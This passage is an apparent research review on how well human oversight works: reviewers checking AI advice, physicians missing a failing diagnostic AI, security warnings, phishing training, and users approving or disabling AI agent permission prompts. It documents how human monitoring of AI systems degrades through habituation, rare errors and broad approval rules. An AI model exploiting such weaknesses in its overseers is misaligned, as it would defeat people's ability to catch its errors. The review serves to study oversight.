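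The framework works as a checklist for finding likely failures, but it doesn't estimate how common they are. Cranor deliberately left the relationships between its parts vague and wrote that its usefulness to security engineers still needed testing.

### Herley's cost argument

Cranor's doubt about frequent password changes was partly about cost. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made cost the whole argument. He was a researcher at Microsoft, and he argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, usually every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming one by Δp. Then the advice is worth following only if

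yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

Herley complained that security experts usually checked only that advice reduced the risk at all, and so treated users' time as free.

Herley's best-known calculation is about phishing. Experts were teaching people to inspect web addresses for signs of fraud, such as "paypa1" with a numeral in place of the last letter. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim lost ten hours sorting out the damage. Averaged over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes each per year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as it would save even if it stopped all phishing.

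He then converted this to money, valuing the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage. The daily minute would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' lost time. Phishers also stole an estimated $60 million a year, but adding that hardly changes the comparison. Banks usually refunded the stolen money, so an individual user had even less reason to spend the minute.

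The advice would still not be worth following if Herley had valued a spare minute at half as much, or a tenth. His assumption that advice can prevent no more harm than attacks now cause matters more. It holds for a new precaution but not for one that people already take, because there might be far more attacks without it. For example, Herley knew of no user whom a certificate error had ever saved, and concluded that practically all such errors were false alarms from legitimate sites. But he also thought that phishers avoided certificates because they didn't want to trigger the warning. A warning may be wrong almost every time it appears because it deters the attacks it would catch. In this case the deterrence may have been worth little, since phishers could simply use pages without certificates.

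When people weigh whether a security task is worth the effort, they can also leave out harm to strangers. Criminals can use an infected computer to attack other people, and its owner has little reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to install an update.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether users weigh the time a security measure takes against the risk it reduces. Each of 150 online workers had a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money and knew their risk of losing it to a simulated hacker. They could add a second login step, a code sent by text message, which cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% for some and from 50% to 5% for others. Slightly more than half of the choices were rational, judged by comparing the money the step protected with the value of the time it took. People chose better when the risk was higher, and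 they tended to stick with their first choice. In real life nobody tells users their exact risk, so they may well do worse.

Herley thought much security advice was beneficial, leaving aside the effort of following it, and he did not encourage people to ignore it. He wanted experts to measure actual harm, withdraw outdated advice, rank the rest and direct it at the people most at risk. The official US list he examined had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Ten years later, Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that experts were still unable or unwilling to say which behaviours mattered most, leaving users with hundreds to attempt.

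### The case against automating

People's mistakes and the expense of their time are reasons to automate security tasks, but Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) argued in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* that automating all of them would often fail users even if the technology worked perfectly. They distinguished fixed rules built into a program, rules that a user or administrator can set, and rules that adapt as the system runs. Fixed rules are the most likely to be wrong for a particular situation, but adaptive ones are harder to understand when they go wrong.

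Their first objection is that many security decisions depend on context. A firewall rule can easily cover an email program, but it can't specify in advance which websites a user will have good reason to trust. Rules for access to shared documents are even harder to set in advance, because working relationships change. Edwards and colleagues cite a collaborative writing tool that assigned permissions by role. The roles kept shifting, and keeping them up to date soon took more effort than the access control was worth.

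Staff at one organisation sometimes left emails unencrypted because they were afraid of looking paranoid to coworkers. Edwards and colleagues, who discuss this example, concede that automatic, invisible encryption might have worked better there.

They also ask whose values an automatic rule enforces. An administrator who has to clean up after a break-in may want strict controls that make other people's work harder. A company can also use the rules for its own ends, as when Canada's second-largest telecommunications provider blocked its subscribers from the website of the Telecommunications Workers Union. A more accurate filter would not have helped, because the filter was doing what the company wanted. This is a problem for Cranor's suggestion of blocking suspicious sites without an override, because users would depend entirely on whoever compiled the list.

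Edwards and colleagues share Bainbridge's worry about the rare case that automation leaves to a person. Someone who has never had to think about spyware suddenly has to decide whether to let an unfamiliar program continue. If the software doesn't prompt the user, it may do damage unnoticed, as when a spam filter permanently deletes an important message. Many users would switch off a filter that did this.

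Edwards and colleagues mostly argue from examples and earlier research, so they cannot say how often automation does more harm than good. Software updates provide some evidence. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of Windows XP made after Microsoft turned on automatic updating by default in Service Pack 2. About 90% of computers with Service Pack 2 were fully up to date, compared with 5% of those with the previous release. People who install a new release may also be more careful about updates, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is very large.

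Wash and colleagues studied 37 graduate students who used Windows 7 and had no formal training in managing computers. They interviewed the students about updates and compared the answers with each computer's logs. Twenty-eight of the students misunderstood what their computer was doing. Of the 35 whose intentions were clear, 12 had computers that were more secure than they intended and nine had less secure ones. One man thought he had turned automatic updates off, but they were still on. A woman who considered urgent updates important believed automatic updates were on when they were off.

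These results count both for and against automation. It protected people who would have chosen less security, and Wash and colleagues warn that making updates easier to control might make computers less safe. But because the automation was hidden, other people didn't realize they had no protection. Imposing changes can also backfire. *Betrayed By Updates*, an interview study of Windows users by Vaniea, Rader and Wash, found that after a bad experience with one update, people often refused later ones, including security updates.

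### When to automate and when to ask

The two sides disagree less than the title of Edwards and colleagues' paper suggests. Cranor refers designers to that paper for the limits of automation, and Edwards and colleagues accept that software should block known malicious code and inspect network traffic, which it can do faster than any administrator. They differ mainly on cases where software is usually right but occasionally makes a mistake that only the user would notice.

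Cranor's advice to remove the person applies best when the right answer is the same for everyone and software recognises it at least as reliably as the user would. Deleting a known virus, for example, is the right choice for almost everyone. The software can make some mistakes if they do little harm and are easy to reverse. More false alarms are acceptable in a spam filter that moves messages to a folder than in one that deletes them. Users still need some way to see what the software is doing, or they will end up like the woman whose updates were off.

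Edwards and colleagues' objection carries more weight when the answer depends on what the user wants or knows, or when whoever writes the rules has different interests from the user. Even then, asking helps only if the user can understand the question. They describe a firewall message that lists a program's file name, a numerical address and a port number, and the user must decide whether to allow the connection. In their alternative, the user reads that she is connecting to an unfamiliar music store and should make sure it is legitimate. She may know something about the store, but she is unlikely to recognise the address. Sometimes the software needn't ask, because it can infer the answer from what she has just done. If she invites a colleague to edit a document, she presumably wants him to be able to open it.

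Herley's test applies even to questions that people can answer well, and its result depends on who they are. Suppose a company's treasurer faces a 2% yearly chance of a phishing fraud that would cost $200,000, and checking addresses for a minute a day would halve that chance. She would spend about six hours a year to prevent an expected loss of $2,000. Even if her time is worth $100 an hour, those hours would cost about $600, so the advice makes sense for her although it made no sense for 180 million people.

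## Experiments on people checking machine advice

In many tasks, software proposes an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, whereas a user checking a web address for signs of fraud has to judge it unaided. Experimenters have compared these pairs of people and software with people working alone and with software working alone.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

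Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues needed a common unit. They used an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (pair's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. The average g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) when the pair was compared with the better of the person and the machine working alone, and +0.64 when it was compared with the person alone. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored about 2.3 points lower. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

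When a rule requires a person to review software that could run by itself, the most important comparison is between the pair and the software alone. The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The pair did better than either alone when people beat the AI (average g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI beat people (average g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of the tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs:

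| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Bird photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

With an AI's advice, people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews were four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, while people who were good at identifying birds were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone. The AI had the same error rate in both tasks, so the difference came entirely from how many of its errors the participants caught and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they analysed, the person made the final decision, so poor judgement about when to overrule the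 AI directly affected the result.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Pairing people with AI reduced performance in tasks with a fixed set of options, such as yes or no. It seemed to improve performance slightly in creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, although that improvement could have been chance. Approving or rejecting an output is a decision with fixed options, so the reduced performance is the more relevant result for mandated review.

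These averages are a poor guide to any particular arrangement. Almost 98% of the variation between effect sizes came from something other than sampling error, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explained only part of it. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may differ from the work people do with AI elsewhere. The newest experiment appeared seven months after ChatGPT's release. AI has improved greatly since then and probably now outperforms people at more of these tasks, which would make the −0.54 average more widely relevant.

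### Feedback and learning

Participants in most of these experiments never found out whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

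The average g against the better of the human or AI alone was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, but both figures were uncertain enough that the true values could be zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, so people need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe.

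Berger and colleagues call this a correlation. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. If that is all they learn, they will overrule fewer of its correct answers but may not catch more of its wrong ones. Many real reviewers, such as loan officers who refuse applicants, get no feedback.

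Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in health care in a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the meta-analysis found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other in sequence. A rule that requires a physician to sign off on finished AI decisions resembles the sequential arrangement.

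### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

A reviewer may matter most when a system that used to work begins to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a failure. It describes all 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians.

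Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats, looked at pictures of the sound, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each. Participants read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it. But the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that they got steadily worse. They were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired the sound of one heart with the picture of another, to give participants an extra sign that the system was badly broken.

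Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this second procedure to keep a reviewer's judgement independent, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. Psychologists call it cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the machine.

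While the AI was 90% accurate, participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. They must have overturned at least a tenth of its correct recommendations, and about a fifth if every participant caught its one mistake.

In the block where the AI was always wrong, participants rejected its advice and answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65% in that block, and those who made their own judgment first scored 52%. Across the whole experiment the two groups did about equally well, so judging first brought no benefit.

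The initial answers of the group that judged first help to explain this result. The accuracy of these answers did not fall significantly over the experiment, but once the AI began to fail, the group's final answers became less accurate than their initial ones. In the last ten recordings, they must have abandoned more right answers than wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

Participants lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

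The experiment has several limits. The AI always got worse from the first ten recordings to the last, so tiredness may explain part of the participants' decline. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched sounds and pictures, so it is unclear which had more effect. Participants could have noticed more errors with a patient in front of them and more information. However, errors might be harder to notice in practice, because the waiting room may be full and a real malfunction might be much subtler than a system that is always wrong.

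One experiment with 24 people in each group does not prove that judging first never works. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But a rule that only tells reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the machine's may achieve little if they can then change it to match.

A hospital could record those first answers and send disagreements to a second physician, or track how often its physicians initially disagreed with the system. A sudden rise in disagreements would be a sign of a malfunction, even if no individual had noticed one. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect failures across many cases.

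A fixed rule can also combine human and machine answers, so that nobody has the chance to give up a correct one. Berger and colleagues note that pairs reliably do better than either party when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 cases. Combining the diagnoses of physicians and five language models gave more accurate results than using either alone, because the two groups often made different errors. This result supports keeping people involved, but the method requires them to diagnose every case, which is much more work than approving a recommendation.

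### When errors are rare

The heart-sound system made an error in at least one recording in ten. A hospital would hope to buy a much more accurate system, and its physicians would then see errors far less often. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested how changing the share of items that were targets affected the errors of people who label data for AI systems. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items were targets, and raised false alarms on more than half of the non-targets when 90% were. These people were labelling items themselves rather than checking a machine's answers, but a reviewer who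 looks for a few wrong outputs among many correct ones has a similar task.

A natural explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see. This affects both of the reviewer's rates in the break-even formula. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases and, because errors are so rare, its reviewer catches only 30% of them but also overturns only 1% of correct outputs. In 1,000 cases she catches six errors and spoils about ten correct answers, so total errors rise from 20 to 24, compared with 57 in the earlier example. A reviewer used to a reliable machine may therefore do less harm than that example suggested, but she also offers little protection against the errors the mandate was meant to catch.

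In the labelling experiments, combining several people's judgements reduced both misses and false alarms in every condition except the few in which individuals were wrong more than half the time. If nine reviewers each independently miss a target 30% of the time, a majority of them will miss it about 10% of the time, but if each misses it 55% of the time, a majority will miss it about 62% of the time. A majority vote can therefore be worse than one reviewer at catching rare errors. Acting on any single objection would avoid this problem but produce more false alarms.

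Reviewers' attention also seems to depend on how recently something went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent that did coding tasks for them. Some of its work contained silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. But if one uneventful task is enough to reduce people's attention, months of uneventful work with a reliable system could reduce it much further. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident that they had not, so asking reviewers how sure they feel would not reveal the problem.

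### Recommendations that discriminate

Laws also rely on reviewers to stop software from discriminating. The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers do this in an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

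The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals later saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, knowing each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well at the addition task or repaid more of the loan.

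About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, professionals had tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also pushed choices against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, partly because professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

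These professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An auditor who counted overrides might have concluded that oversight was working well, although the professionals were not specifically rejecting the discriminatory advice. By rejecting so much of the generic AI's advice, they probably reduced the effect of its bias, but they did not eliminate it.

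People may follow biased advice more closely when the options seem equally good, because they have less reason to reject it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The participants' choices tended to mirror the simulated AI's bias.

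Both experiments are simpler than real hiring. The European professionals never met an applicant, and each choice was worth only a few euros. Interviews with 13 of them suggest that the workplace could make matters worse, because they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI, which could reveal a pattern that no reviewer would see in a single pair of applicants.

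### The argument for leaving physicians out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue from the experimental results that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI. They limit the claim to five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better at these tasks, they argue, a physician who tries to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030.

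The first of the two steps in their argument is that AI already matches or beats physicians. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes the evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those who relied on physicians.

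These studies compare AI with other ways of providing care and do not test whether a physician improves the AI's decisions by checking them. On that question, the essay relies on the results of Vaccaro and colleagues and on the review of 52 clinical studies. It gives two reasons why physicians might make the AI's decisions worse. One is algorithm aversion, which about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found and which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, which researchers have documented among endoscopists who use AI. The essay also cites chess, where teams of people and computers were once the strongest players but had fallen behind computers alone by 2017.

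The second step is weaker than the first. A meta-analysis of varied tasks, only some of them medical, can show that adding a person often worsens results when the AI is better, but not that it will do so in a particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues write that including people may still be worthwhile in fields such as radiology, even where AI is more accurate on average, if people prevent rare but very serious errors.

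The heart-sound experiment partly supports each side. When the AI worked well, physician review lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict. When the AI was broken and always wrong, review raised accuracy by 58 points. If the AI could only work well or be broken in this way, and every error mattered equally, review would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital should notice such a system and switch it off long before then. The case for review is stronger if the failures are hard to detect otherwise and do much more harm than the everyday errors physicians introduce.

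The essay has substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and liability, regulation and payment rules make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. A few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example at diagnosing one kind of irregular heartbeat. Language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. Physicians are also still needed for surgery, childbirth and other procedures that robots cannot do alone.

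Two of the authors could profit if the medical profession accepted their argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which treats patients online using AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist with investments in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, but it doesn't make the experiments wrong. In a reply to the essay, the physician Vinay Prasad says it is entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, whether or not those doctors use AI.

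American medical associations disagree with the essay. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should be limited to a supportive role and should not replace physicians' decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI assists physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA has an interest in the outcome too, because it represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

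According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte pointed out that several of the studies were simulations without blinding, and that not all of them support the essay's conclusion. The article also cites research published in Nature in February 2026, which found that most patients in real use could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his forecast concerned the next four. His reply addresses the complaint that AI is not ready now, but gives no new evidence that a physician's review would make its results worse.

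Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, accepts that people sometimes make the result worse when they work with a machine. He still thinks physicians are irreplaceable for tasks such as telling a patient about a grim prognosis. He could be right even if physicians should stop checking the AI's diagnoses, since a hospital could have software make the diagnosis and a physician explain it.

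The AMA's own position has since become more flexible. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, by Kallur, describes nonbinding AMA guidance from October 2026 on AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and it allows the amount of human oversight to change with the evidence and the AI's performance. This approach is closer to what the experiments support than a rule that always requires a physician.

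### What short experiments miss

Experiments like these mostly measure average accuracy on a fixed set of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually assessed short-term performance on a task and seldom looked at patient outcomes. Most of the studies reported that teams of people and AI did well. Many researchers discussed accountability and patient safety, but few tested them.

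Rare catastrophic errors are especially hard to study in experiments. If an AI system makes one in every 10,000 cases, an experiment with 30 randomly chosen cases has about a 0.3% chance of including one, and recruiting more participants doesn't help if they all see the same cases. The experimenter can plant an error, but one in 30 cases is more than 300 times the real rate. Since people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, the experiment would probably overstate how well reviewers catch them in real use.

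Short experiments also miss changes that take months. A reviewer might learn a system's weaknesses and get better at catching its errors, as Berger and colleagues hope, or she might come to trust it too much and lose the skill she needs to check it. Making physicians judge each case first did not improve their accuracy, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it might preserve their skills, a benefit that a single-session experiment cannot detect.

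Participants rarely face the consequences that a real reviewer does, such as being sued over a wrong answer. A physician may accept AI advice she doubts because, if she rejects it and harms a patient, she may have to justify that decision in court. Another may reject good advice because she fears that nobody will excuse her for trusting a machine. These fears could change how often reviewers catch errors and how often they replace correct answers with wrong ones, so rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in a hospital.

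## Measurements of security warnings and approval prompts

Researchers can check laboratory results on security warnings against ordinary use, because browser makers can count what users do when a warning appears. People took warnings much more seriously in ordinary use than many of the experiments had suggested.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

When a browser shows a certificate warning, it usually cannot tell whether an attacker is intercepting the connection or the site's owner has configured the server badly. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people as they looked up information online. According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% continued to their bank's website in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did in Firefox 3, which had a different warning. On a university library's site, where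 they had less to lose, the figures were five to ten percentage points higher. Yet when the *Crying Wolf* team surveyed 409 people online, fewer than half said they would continue.

The laboratory setting probably made people less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a repeat of the experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 57 people saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, while the others played a role and put nothing of their own at risk. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

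The form of the warning also mattered. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people to compare what Cranor calls passive and active warnings. Internet Explorer's passive warning failed to protect 90% of the people who saw it, and its active warning failed to protect 45%. Nobody who saw Firefox's active warning fell for the attack.

### Habituation in the brain

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation by showing people security warnings inside a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

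In an earlier scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that brain activity also fell when people repeatedly saw images of ordinary software, though it fell more for security warnings. They concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. If they are right, telling reviewers to pay attention will do little good, and changing the warning may do more. The 2015 study found that people habituated substantially less to a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance, than to a conventional one. This held both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

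A person can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly, so less visual activity doesn't prove that anyone made a worse decision. Habituation is more dangerous when a warning looks the same whether or not the threat is real. Certificate warnings have this problem, as do approval screens that show a dangerous command the same way as the hundred harmless ones before it.

### Warnings in ordinary use

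Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013 to users who had agreed to share statistics. Users could choose to bypass any of these warnings. Some concerned certificates, and the others websites on a list of known phishing and malware sites.

| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | How often users continued |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware or phishing | 1 | About a tenth of the time |
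| Chrome, malware or phishing | 2 | About a quarter of the time |
| Firefox, certificate | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | 1 | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which was the right response because nearly all of those warnings were correct. Firefox's certificate warning took two more clicks to dismiss than Chrome's, and users continued past it less than half as often. The extra clicks can't fully explain this difference, because people were least likely to dismiss Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, which took only one click.

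Some of the gap between the two browsers could also come from how they handled repeat visits. By default, Firefox permanently remembered that a user had accepted a certificate. Someone who visited the same badly configured site every day would see one warning in Firefox but a new one each day in Chrome, and would probably dismiss it each time.

Some users clearly thought about what they were doing. Chrome users' choices varied with the type of certificate error, and a fifth of the Firefox users who continued first switched off the option to remember their choice. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often. Those users may have been overconfident or good at recognising false alarms. The click-through rate cannot show which, because it does not distinguish informed clicks from reckless ones.

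### Training staff to spot phishing

Many employers train staff with simulated phishing emails. In a method called embedded training, an employee who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested embedded training at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, 14,733 of them each received eight simulated phishing emails during their normal work. The company randomly assigned them to see a short warning, a detailed warning or no warning above these emails. It also randomly and separately assigned them to receive embedded training or not.

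Staff clicked on only 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of staff clicked at least once. People who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, compared with 3.6% for those who saw the short warning and 3.3% for those who saw the detailed one. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. Training seemed to increase clicking, since the half of the staff assigned to it clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the other half. Lain and colleagues suggest that training may have given people a false sense that the company's security would protect them. Nobody had to read the training page, so compulsory training might have a different effect.

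*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees in the control group who clicked a phishing link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. Training lowered the share of people who clicked by only about two percentage points.

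The choice of phishing email made a much larger difference than training did. Of the ten emails in the trial, some fooled 1–2% of recipients and others fooled more than 30%. An employer who sent a convincing email in January and a clumsy one in June could easily mistake the improvement for an effect of training. Some earlier studies that reported that training worked had no untrained control group to rule this out.

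Few people received much training. About 10% of recipients fell for a typical email, so about 90% saw no training page that month. More than half of the visits to training pages ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful anyway. UC San Diego Health also required an annual security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked.

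An attacker may need only one employee to make a mistake. If a phishing email reaches 100 people and each has an independent 3.6% chance of clicking, which was the rate with a short warning, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. The warnings worked much better than training, but they would still not make it safe to depend on everyone's vigilance.

Relying on at least one recipient to spot a phishing email is much more realistic than relying on all of them. The company that Lain and colleagues studied also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and participants reported about 9% of the simulated phishing emails. At that rate, at least one of 100 recipients would almost certainly report the email. The reports came fast enough to reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch, and they exposed hundreds of real, previously unknown campaigns.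 Software analysed each reported email first, which kept the IT department's workload manageable.

### Replacing vigilance with software

Organisations now leave much of the work of spotting malicious emails to software. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that a filter blocks half of them. It adds that even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails, which employees would then have to recognise.

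Akhawe and Felt explain that browsers show an error page the user cannot bypass when an attack is certain, and let the user decide only when the warning might be a false alarm. Automatic updates remove another decision from the user. Wash and colleagues cite Windows XP figures which suggest that automatic updates greatly increased the share of computers with current security fixes.

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects people even when a fake website has fooled them. A passkey or hardware security key works only with the genuine site's address, so the user has no password to type into the imitation. It helps little if the real site still accepts a password as an alternative. It also protects only the login, so it would not stop anyone from opening a malicious attachment. Three of the eight emails in Lain and colleagues' trial carried an attachment instead of a link.

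### How often people approve what AI agents do

AI agents began showing users many more security prompts while other software was showing fewer. An agent can run commands, change files and send messages, and many agents show an approval prompt first. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally did this by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

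Many users set up their tools to show fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

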